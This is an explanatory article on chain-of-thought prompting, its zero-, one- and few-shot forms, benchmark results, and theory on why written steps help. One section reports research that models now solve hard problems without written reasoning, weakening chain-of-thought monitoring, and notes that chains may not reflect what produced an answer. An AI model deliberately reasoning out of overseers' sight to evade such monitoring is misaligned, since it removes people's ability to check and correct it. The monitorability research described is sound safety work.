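# Chain-of-thought prompting: zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot methods, their cost and their reliability

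## What chain-of-thought prompting is

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives its final answer. A user can ask for the steps directly or put one or more solved problems before the question for the model to imitate. The technique got its name in 2022, when it raised the scores of contemporary models on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, sometimes several times over. Many newer models write long chains without being asked, so it is now less clear how much the 2022 prompts still help and what experiments that use them measure.

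A language model estimates which token is likely to come next in a text. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks, and digits or runs of digits. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Each token the model produces therefore becomes part of the input for the next one, just as the user's words are.

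Written steps can change a model's answer because the model generates each token using the text it has already written. After writing "23 − 20 = 3", it can use that 3 in the next calculation. If it goes straight to the answer, it has to do any subtraction inside the network before it produces the first token of the answer.

### One problem, four prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a cafeteria. It has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? (Nine.) Four prompts for that problem might look like this:

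| Method | What the prompt contains | What the model should write next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The apple problem, then "The answer is" | A number |
| Zero-shot CoT | The apple problem, then "Let's think step by step" | Steps in whatever form, then a number |
| One-shot CoT | A solved problem about tennis balls, with its steps and answer, then the apple problem | Steps like those in the tennis-ball solution, then a number |
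| Few-shot CoT | Several solved problems with steps and answers, then the apple problem | Steps like those in the solutions, then a number |

The tennis-ball problem comes from the same paper. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues compare two prompts that use this problem as the solved example. When the example gave only the answer, the model answered that the cafeteria had 27 apples. When it included the steps, the model calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

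One hand-picked example proves little, but the wrong answer in it also came after a solved problem. Direct answering can be one-shot or few-shot too, and in papers from 2022 a row labelled "few-shot" normally means questions and answers without steps. Comparing that row with a zero-shot CoT row changes both whether the prompt includes examples and whether it elicits steps.

A shot is a demonstration inside the prompt, and the term is older than chain of thought (CoT). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls a prompt zero-shot if it has only an instruction, one-shot if it adds a single demonstration, and few-shot if it adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 at the time. In CoT work, a demonstration is usually called an exemplar and consists of a question, its steps and its answer. CoT prompts tend to need fewer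 demonstrations. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used the same eight on all but one of their arithmetic tests.

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, unchanged. An exemplar only influences what the model writes after it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, typically on thousands of examples.

### Two draws

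Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat the procedure as a small probabilistic program. Write r for the chain and a for the answer. The model first draws a chain, then draws an answer given that chain:

r ~ P(r | prompt)

a ~ P(a | prompt, r)

The first draw is really a long run of small ones, a token at a time. The overall chance of some answer is a sum over every chain the model might have written:

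P(a | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(a | prompt, r), summed over all r

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the chains a model writes for the apple problem are sound, and that the model gives the correct answer, 9, after 95% of sound chains and 10% of faulty ones. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 78%. A prompt could raise that figure by producing more sound chains, or by making the answer follow more reliably from the chain.

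Nobody can compute the exact sum, because there are too many possible chains. Dohan and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to use one likely chain in place of all of them. The alternative, self-consistency, is to sample several chains and take the most common final answer.

An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" mainly affects the reasoning that the model generates before its answer. It makes the model more likely to write text that looks like working, but it doesn't specify what the working should contain and does little to determine the form of the answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) therefore prompted the model twice in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, the source of that phrase. The second prompt contained the question, the chain and a lead-in such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could pick out the number,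 a step called answer extraction.

An exemplar influences both the reasoning and the answer that the model generates. It shows what a step looks like, roughly how many steps to write, what notation to use and how to state the result. If every exemplar ends with "The answer is" and a number, the model's output will probably end that way too, which makes a second prompt to extract the answer unnecessary.

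The prompt appears in the second draw as well as the first, so the formula does not force the answer to depend on the chain. A model could produce its answer from the question alone and write steps that have no bearing on it, and the two draws would look the same from outside. Faithfulness is the extent to which a chain reflects what actually determined the answer, and a high score does not establish it.

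What the model writes first depends heavily on how it was trained. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, but not specifically to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Kojima and colleagues used for most of their tests, is an example. A reasoning model has had training, largely by reinforcement learning (trying problems and receiving a reward for success), that leads it to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one.

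A reasoning model usually writes its chain in a separate marked span called the reasoning trace. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same two draws for such models, first the trace r and then the answer. They note that the probability of an answer summed over traces differs from its probability when the model does no thinking. A model's score when answering directly therefore doesn't estimate how it would perform with a chain. A user who tells a reasoning model to think step by step is asking for a chain it would have produced anyway.

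### Before 2022

Researchers first used training to get models to reach answers through written steps. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale, and built a network that produced a rationale before choosing an option. Standard networks of the period did no better than chance on these problems, while theirs doubled the baseline's accuracy.

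Four years later Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned models of the GPT-3 family on full written solutions. A version with 6 billion parameters (individual weights) solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the steps a little, because the models called a calculator through annotations inside the written solution, and the answer-only version presumably couldn't use it.

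Results that year were mixed. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) found that models did worse on competition problems when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered immediately. Training them on solutions written by people still improved accuracy by 10% in relative terms.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) came closest to the later method in *Show Your Work*. They reasoned that a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation before it produces an output, however hard the problem, and that it could overcome this limit by writing intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then 86. Most of their experiments involved fine-tuning, but one was effectively few-shot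 CoT. Without fine-tuning, they put four worked examples in the prompt of a 137-billion-parameter model and asked it to evaluate polynomials. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

In 2022, researchers began using prompting alone to get models to reason step by step. Wei and colleagues argued that large sets of good rationales are expensive to write, so they used a handful of examples in the prompt instead. Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples too, with some loss of accuracy.

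### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these prompts comes from four sets of questions. MultiArith has 600 school word problems that each take two operations, such as an addition followed by a subtraction. Roy and Roth (2016) collected the problems from a worksheet website for *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, where they called the set Commoncore, and the system they built for such problems solved 45.2% of it. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Many papers use a 500-problem subset of it, MATH-500.

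*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which domain experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Experts get about 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question get 34%. The hardest 198 questions form GPQA Diamond. Guessing scores 25% on this subset, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Later models have scored much higher.

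The older test sets are now largely solved. In 2021 the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, and they extrapolated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 94.4% on a sample of MATH-500 and 94.6% on a sample of GSM8K. Few-shot CoT had already reached 93% on MultiArith in tests by Kojima and colleagues. A model that scores 94% can gain at most six points, so a prompt that makes no difference to its GSM8K score may fail only because there is so little left to improve. The gains reported in the early papers came from models that did poorly on these problems.

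### Three senses of "reliable"

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, usually from a single try at each. People who call a prompt reliable often mean that it gives high accuracy, but they may mean either of two other things, and a prompt can improve one of the three while making another worse.

Repeat consistency is how often a model gets the right answer when asked the same question many times. A model that always solves the same half of a test and always fails the other half has an accuracy of 50%, as does a model with an even chance on every question. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked every question 25 times, and one of their measures was the share of questions a model got right all 25 times. The first model would score 50% on that measure and the second almost zero. This standard is strict because,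 if the tries are independent, a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only about a 7% chance of getting it right all 25 times.

Temperature controls how freely a model departs from the most probable token. Setting it to zero should make the model always choose that token, but this does not fully eliminate variation in its answers. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question 100 times at temperature zero and got inconsistent answers to identical prompts.

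Some authors use "consistency" more loosely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages over tasks. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. The score measures predictability, which is worth knowing, but a high score need not mean many right answers.

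The remaining sense is robustness to wording, meaning that the result holds when the same question is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy on reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can hide changes on individual questions, because new errors and new correct answers may cancel out. Faghih and colleagues looked at individual questions across 13 models and four benchmarks. Overall accuracy typically differed by no more than five points between wordings, while the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. A few of those switches may have occurred because the rewordings, which a model wrote, changed the question's meaning. But human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the rewordings, depending on the benchmark, kept the original meaning, so faulty rewordings don't explain most of the switches in the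 worst cases.

The GPT-4o tests at temperature zero showed the same pattern. Swapping "please" for "I order you" raised or lowered accuracy on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points, but the differences evened out over the whole set. A later study, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found no reliable way to predict which questions a given wording would help.

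## When written steps improve an answer, and why

The first decision is whether to ask for written steps at all. They take longer to generate and cost more than a bare answer, and on a large share of questions they add almost nothing. They help most when the answer depends on a calculation too long for the model to finish before it writes its first token. A mathematical argument supports this, and most of the experiments are consistent with it. The length of calculation that models can finish without written steps has changed since 2022.

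### Layers, and why writing gets around them

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and passes the results to the next layer. The top layer's output at the last token gives the probabilities for the next token.

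A layer updates all the tokens at once, so a longer question allows more computation in parallel but adds no layers to work through in sequence. Nye and colleagues meant their scratchpad to overcome this limit. In a 96-layer model, a result that appears in layer 60 can feed into layers 61 to 96, but it can get back to layer 1 only through the text the model writes. Each written token enters layer 1 on the next pass, and all 96 layers can build on it. A chain of 50 tokens therefore allows up to 50 × 96, or 4,800, layers of work in sequence.

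Take five balls in a row, marked A to E, and swap them in pairs by position:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 3rd | C B A D E |
| 2nd and 5th | C E A D B |
| 3rd and 4th | C E D A B |
| 1st and 5th | B E D A C |
| 2nd and 3rd | B D E A C |

After the five swaps, ball E is third. A model that writes out the row after each swap only has to copy the row above and exchange two letters each time, while a model that answers directly has to combine all five swaps inside the network.

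A network doesn't have to combine the swaps from first to last, though. Two neighbouring swaps amount to one rearrangement, so it could combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Five swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. A deep network could in principle handle a long list this way, if training had produced layers that do it. But the network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list would need more rounds than it can carry out.

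Some tasks look serial but can be done in parallel. One of the puzzles that Wei and colleagues used asks whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after some people flip it and others leave it alone. The answer depends only on the number of flips, which a network can count in parallel. Their exemplar for the puzzle counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd. A story with twenty events may therefore need as many as twenty dependent calculations or as few as one.

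### What the theorems prove

In 2023 and 2024 several groups turned this argument into theorems. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed depth, grow no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, and use gates that count how many of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the network's arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length, which is generous compared with real hardware.

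Tracking five balls through a list of swaps of any length is one of the hardest problems in a second class, NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. Complexity theorists generally think NC¹ is bigger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can track the balls through lists of every length. This limit doesn't apply to four balls or fewer, because their rearrangements have a simpler group structure that fixed-depth circuits can handle.

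Guhao Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), found the same kind of limits for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They also gave a theoretical construction of constant-size transformers that solve both problems when they write out the derivation.

The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little. A number proportional to the length itself is enough to follow any system with a fixed number of states, given a small change to how the network normalises its numbers. The five balls are such a system, with 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, the transformer can solve any problem that an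 ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for circuits, which is roughly that T written steps are enough for any calculation a circuit with T gates can do. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks that included composing permutations, which is the general form of the ball problem. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in the shallower networks.

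These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they establish that a given model must fail on swap lists beyond some length, but they don't give the length. A model that gets most lists right and some wrong doesn't contradict them. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. All of the results are also only about calculation, so if a model doesn't know who wrote a particular novel, 4,800 layers of sequential work won't produce the name.

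### Three ways to break a chain

So steps could help by making a long serial calculation possible. They may have helped for another reason in the 2022 experiments, because a chain of thought changes several things at once: it puts an equation on the page, adds tokens, and fills the prompt with relevant text. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing three altered prompts on two Google models, LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion).

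In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems with one or two operations, where the equation is easy to read off the question (23 − 20 + 6 for the cafeteria's apples). It didn't help much on GSM8K, so stating an equation can't by itself explain the gains from chain-of-thought prompting there. Wei and colleagues concluded that the GSM8K problems were too hard to translate into an equation without some reasoning in words first.

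The second prompt had the model write a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answering, so the extra computation from the added tokens did not help on its own.

The third comparison put the reasoning after the answer. The exemplars in the prompt still contained the same worked reasoning, but a model writes from left to right, so the reasoning it wrote after its answer couldn't have influenced that answer. Accuracy was again about the same as with direct answering. This is the neatest of the three comparisons because only the order of the words differs. If the exemplars had helped by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, they should have improved accuracy here as well.

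The test with dots couldn't show whether a model might learn to use them for computation, because LaMDA and PaLM had never been trained to do so. To investigate this, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers from scratch in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They used artificial problems, including one that asked whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of meaningless filler tokens, the models learned to solve problems that they could not solve when answering immediately.

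The two findings are compatible, and the account of layers explains why. A dot is the same dot whatever the network has computed, so writing it sends no result back to layer 1. But each dot adds a position where the network can compute in parallel. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples, and many positions can share the work of checking them. Even for the triples, Pfau and colleagues found the skill hard to teach. The models needed training examples that showed the parallel calculation explicitly, and ordinary step-by-step examples didn't teach it. Filler tokens can therefore help a model that has learned to use them on a problem that divides into independent parts, but they can't replace written steps when each result depends on the one before, as in the ball-swapping problem.

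Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had led LaMDA to a correct answer on GSM8K, and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right number by luck. Of 50 chains that had led to a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with a slip in arithmetic or a missing step, and 54% contained serious errors of understanding or coherence. We would expect this pattern if the answers came from the chains, though it doesn't prove that they did. Small models at the time wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than when they answered directly. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

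The benefit also depended on the difficulty of the problem. Written steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K. On a set of problems that take a single operation, they changed scores very little or lowered them, as one would expect if the network can easily do a single operation without writing out steps.

### Gains by kind of task

Chain-of-thought prompting spread quickly from arithmetic to everything else, and many people came to expect that steps would improve any task involving some reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, put that expectation to a broad test. They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average differences in score were as follows:

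| Kind of task | Points gained by writing steps |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic (sorting words, tracking objects) | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other kinds together | 0.7 |

Even the 0.7 gain may overstate the method's benefit. Sprague and colleagues point out that writing out steps uses more computation than answering directly, and that a fair comparison would allow direct answering just as much, for instance by pooling the answers to several prompts.

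Published papers are a skewed sample, since researchers tend to test a method where they expect it to work. So Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found much the same pattern as in the published papers. Telling the models to reason step by step raised scores by up to 41.6 points on MATH and 66.9 on GSM8K. It made little or no difference on commonsense questions, reading comprehension and language understanding. Adding examples to the prompts hardly changed which tasks benefited.

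For someone with a mixed workload, the most useful result in *To CoT or not to CoT?* comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. The paper sorts the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from writing steps. For the rest, the paper reports no feature that predicted when steps would help. The equals sign can't always be used to predict a gain in advance, because it may appear only in the response, once the model has started calculating. But the pattern is easy to check on a small sample.

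Across the 13 datasets that test knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, written steps produced a statistically significant gain, under a strict threshold, in 59 of the 182 pairings of model and dataset. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and a harder version of it, where the mathematical questions explain most of the improvement. Ten of the 14 models also gained on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but there was no overall gain on MuSiQue, where a model must also chain several facts together. Evidently, written steps don't help just because a question takes more than one step. It may well be that a model can look up two facts and join them without writing the steps down, but can't multiply two three-digit numbers that way.

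Several other apparent exceptions in the literature contain hidden calculation. One test of spatial reasoning mostly requires counting paces. Each question in a set on moral scenarios presents two situations and requires a single letter for the pair of verdicts, so the model must judge each situation and then combine the verdicts.

#### Making a plan and carrying it out

In a chain of thought for a word problem, the model first turns the story into a set of quantities and relations, then works out the result. To test which stage benefits from written steps, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic puzzles. The model then gave the answer straight from its plan, worked through the plan step by step, or had the plan executed by a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover. They compared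 these three conditions with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with direct answering.

On many datasets, models needed to trace the execution in writing to do well, particularly in mathematics. The plan alone did not account for most of the improvement. The outside program beat written steps in most settings, so Sprague and colleagues called chain-of-thought "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers". If a task is a calculation and the model has access to a code interpreter, asking for code is usually better than asking for steps.

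This conflicts a little with the equation-only test of 2022, where the hard part seemed to be understanding the problem well enough to write the equation, rather than doing the sums. The main reason is probably that the models had changed. Those of 2022 often misread word problems, as the errors in LaMDA's chains show, while those of 2024 could usually write the right program but needed steps to calculate its result correctly. The tests also differ, because a Python program with a line for each quantity is already a sort of chain, while a single equation is much terser.

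### Tasks on which steps do harm

People sometimes do worse when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) took six tasks on which psychologists had found this effect and gave them to language models and to models that also accept images. The models did markedly worse with a chain of thought on three of the tasks: learning the hidden pattern behind strings of letters, recognising faces, and classifying items by a rule that has exceptions. On the other three, a chain of thought brought some gains and some losses, and left some models unaffected.

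The figure that people quote from this work, a loss of 36.3 percentage points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model that answered without steps. The two models were trained differently, so the gap includes the effects of other differences between them and is a poor estimate of how much steps would lower a single model's score. The broader finding of losses on three tasks doesn't depend on this figure.

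A plausible explanation is that words convey some kinds of information poorly. A description of a face leaves out most of what distinguishes it from similar faces, and once the description is in the text, the model's answer depends partly on it. A misleading chain can therefore make a right answer less likely than if the model had answered from the question alone.

Later work on reasoning models finds the same unevenness on verbal tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, found that extended thinking helped when the literal reading of a question was wrong and the model had to consider the social context. It made answers worse on questions about naive physics and on trick questions about the scope of a word. On those, the model's first answer was sometimes right, and further reasoning gave the model chances to abandon it.

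*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looked at theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a character in a story believes or wants. Reasoning models that wrote more tended to fail more. That proves little on its own, since a hard question will produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. But capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which a difference in difficulty alone wouldn't explain. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason first and then match the result to an option countered this.

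*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If, for example, each step had a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never caught its mistakes, a chain of 20 steps would be free of error 82% of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 37%. But packing the work into fewer, larger steps makes each one more likely to fail, so the best length lies in between. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues that takes this view and finds that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself proposes instead that the errors come from limits on the network's attention rather than from the difficulty of each step.

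### How much models now do without steps

The theorems don't specify how much a model can do in one pass, and for the best models that amount has risen sharply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, tracks this ability because it affects safety. People often monitor AI systems by reading the chain of thought, which works less well if a model can do difficult things without writing one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

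According to an account of the tests on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model took. They are also a poor guide to the number of serial steps involved, because a student may spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model finds at once.

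Even so, few students of that standard would need six minutes for a GSM8K problem. The strongest current models can probably answer most such questions correctly without written steps, and the 66.9-point gain of 2024 probably applies to a kind of model that is being replaced. This is not true of smaller and cheaper models, which many people use.

A base model's perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes of architecture also help. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that it is consistent enough for laboratories to publish both measures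 together. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation can't isolate the cause. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to ask for steps, since a better base model needs them for fewer tasks either way.

The changes in architecture bear on the argument about layers. Before Astra's release, The Information reported that it was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping makes a network deeper without adding weights, but if the number of loops is fixed, the depth is still fixed and the theorems still apply. The change in depth also seems modest. The Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, from 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two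 of GPT-4's.

If that's right, added depth probably explains only part of the jump from six minutes to 40. The rest would have to come from doing more within each layer, from parallel shortcuts like the pairing of swaps, or from recalling results that weaker models have to derive. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning writer whose essay the same article translates, makes the related point that capable models write shorter chains because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He compares two models in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Sol. Luna, the weaker one, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance.

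The limit still applies, because even the best model will need to write the rows down once the swap list is long enough.

### Deciding for a particular task

A reasonable way to start is to list the intermediate results a careful person would need for a typical question and note which depend on others. The length of the longest run in which each result needs the one before it is what matters. For example, ten swaps make a run of ten, or four rounds if the network has learned to combine them in pairs, while ten facts that a model can check independently make a run of one.

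| Task | Longest dependent run | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital of a country | None | Direct answering |
| Sorting reviews into positive and negative | None, or very short | Direct answering |
| Matching a face to a photograph | None that words capture well | Direct answering |
| Answering a question that joins two facts | Two | Direct answering, then steps if it fails |
| Working out a bill with discounts, tax and a split | Four or five | Steps, or code if the model can run it |
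| Following five balls through 60 swaps | 60 | Code, or steps with every row written out |

Guesses are least reliable in the middle of that table, where the boundary has moved most. A small trial settles the question better than any general finding. The trial runs the same model on about 100 questions with known answers, with and without steps, and counts how many answers change in each direction. If steps correct 14 answers and spoil five, the net gain is nine points, but a split at least that lopsided would turn up in about 6% of such trials even if steps made no real difference. So 100 questions can reveal a large benefit but are too few to confirm a small one. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, it's worth asking each question several times, as Meincke and colleagues did.

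The trial only works if the model gives its direct answer without reasoning first. Sprague and colleagues checked how early the answer appeared in the output, to make sure that models hadn't written any working before it. Reasoning models need more careful checking because, as *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes, they may keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. Reading a few of the chains can also help show whether the steps matter. If they contain equations, running totals or updated lists that the answer draws on, the steps probably contribute to it. If they restate the question and then announce a choice, the model could most likely have made the same choice without them.

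## Asking for steps with an instruction alone (zero-shot)

Zero-shot CoT takes the least work to set up, because the user adds one sentence to the question and writes no examples. In 2022 that sentence raised some scores by 60 points or more. It helps recent models much less, partly because they often write steps without it.

### Two calls to the model

The two prompts of Kojima and colleagues are easiest to follow on one of their problems, in which a man buys boxes of sweets. Shortened and slightly reworded, the two calls look like this:

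| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| First prompt | Q: Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box. How many pieces does he have? A: Let's think step by step. |
| The model adds | 2 × 4 = 8 chocolates. 5 × 4 = 20 caramels. 8 + 20 = 28. That makes 28 pieces in |
| Second prompt | Q: Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box. How many pieces does he have? A: Let's think step by step. 2 × 4 = 8 chocolates. 5 × 4 = 20 caramels. 8 + 20 = 28. That makes 28 pieces in Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is |
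| The model adds | 28. |

The trigger sentence comes after "A:", where the model's answer would begin, so the model continues from it. This is an early form of prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's output for it. The model then wrote up to 128 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step. Adam's chain stopped mid-sentence, presumably at that limit, but it had already reached 28.

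The lead-in at the end of the second prompt depends on the type of answer. For a multiple-choice question it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". For a yes-or-no question, "(Yes or No)" replaces "(arabic numerals)".

A short program extracts the answer from what the model writes next. If the answer should be a number, the program deletes any commas and takes the first number it finds, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For multiple choice, it takes the first capital letter that names an option, and for yes-or-no questions, the first "yes" or "no". Direct answering used the same parsing rules and almost the same lead-ins, but needed only one call.

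### Results in 2022

These are the accuracies, in percent, that Kojima and colleagues got from text-davinci-002 on six of their twelve test sets:

| Test set | Direct answering | Zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AddSub (simple addition and subtraction problems) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Tracking three objects through swaps | 31.3 | 52.4 |
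| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The gains are large on problems that take several steps, and absent on AddSub, where problems rarely take more than one. On CommonsenseQA, reasoning in steps sometimes led the model away from the obvious answer. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model correctly chose a child's room when it answered directly. With the trigger, it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house, and chose "house".

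The instruction worked only with a large model. On MultiArith, it raised the accuracy of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 3.3% to 19.0%, but it raised the accuracy of a version with 6.7 billion parameters only from 1.5% to 2.3%.

The trigger can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, PaLM answered 35.3% of the questions correctly only with the trigger and 4.8% only without it. That 4.8% is more than a third of the 12.5% it answered correctly without the trigger. Some of the losses had nothing to do with reasoning, because the added sentence occasionally made PaLM output endless blank lines.

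### How much the wording matters

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. Nine of them encouraged reasoning, and the other seven were misleading or irrelevant. A selection:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
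| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| No opening (direct answering) | 17.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

Even the weakest sentence that encouraged reasoning beat direct answering by 28 points, while the irrelevant ones scored about the same as direct answering or lower. The added sentence therefore has to get the model to show some working. The top two sentences differ by about eight questions out of 600, which is too few to rank them.

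The single word "First," probably did so well because it opens the answer, and an answer that begins that way almost has to continue with a step. "Let's think" is an unfinished sentence that can continue in other ways. One problem asked how long 16 sweets would last Megan if she ate 8 a day. The model continued "Let's think" with "about this in terms of days" and concluded that she would receive sweets for 16 days.

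In a chat interface, the user's words usually go into the request rather than the start of the reply. The sentence then works as an instruction that the model may not follow, so the rankings in this table may not apply.

### How the method fails

Kojima and colleagues read 50 of the wrong answers on MultiArith. Most contained ordinary errors of logic or arithmetic, but some mistakes were more typical of zero-shot prompting.

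Sometimes the model restates the question without reasoning about it. In one problem, 12 people are waiting for the bumper cars, 10 leave and 15 more arrive. The model repeated these facts and concluded that 15 people were in line, when the answer is 17. A chain like this can look like reasoning because it uses phrases such as "that means", but it contains no calculation, and its final number comes from the question.

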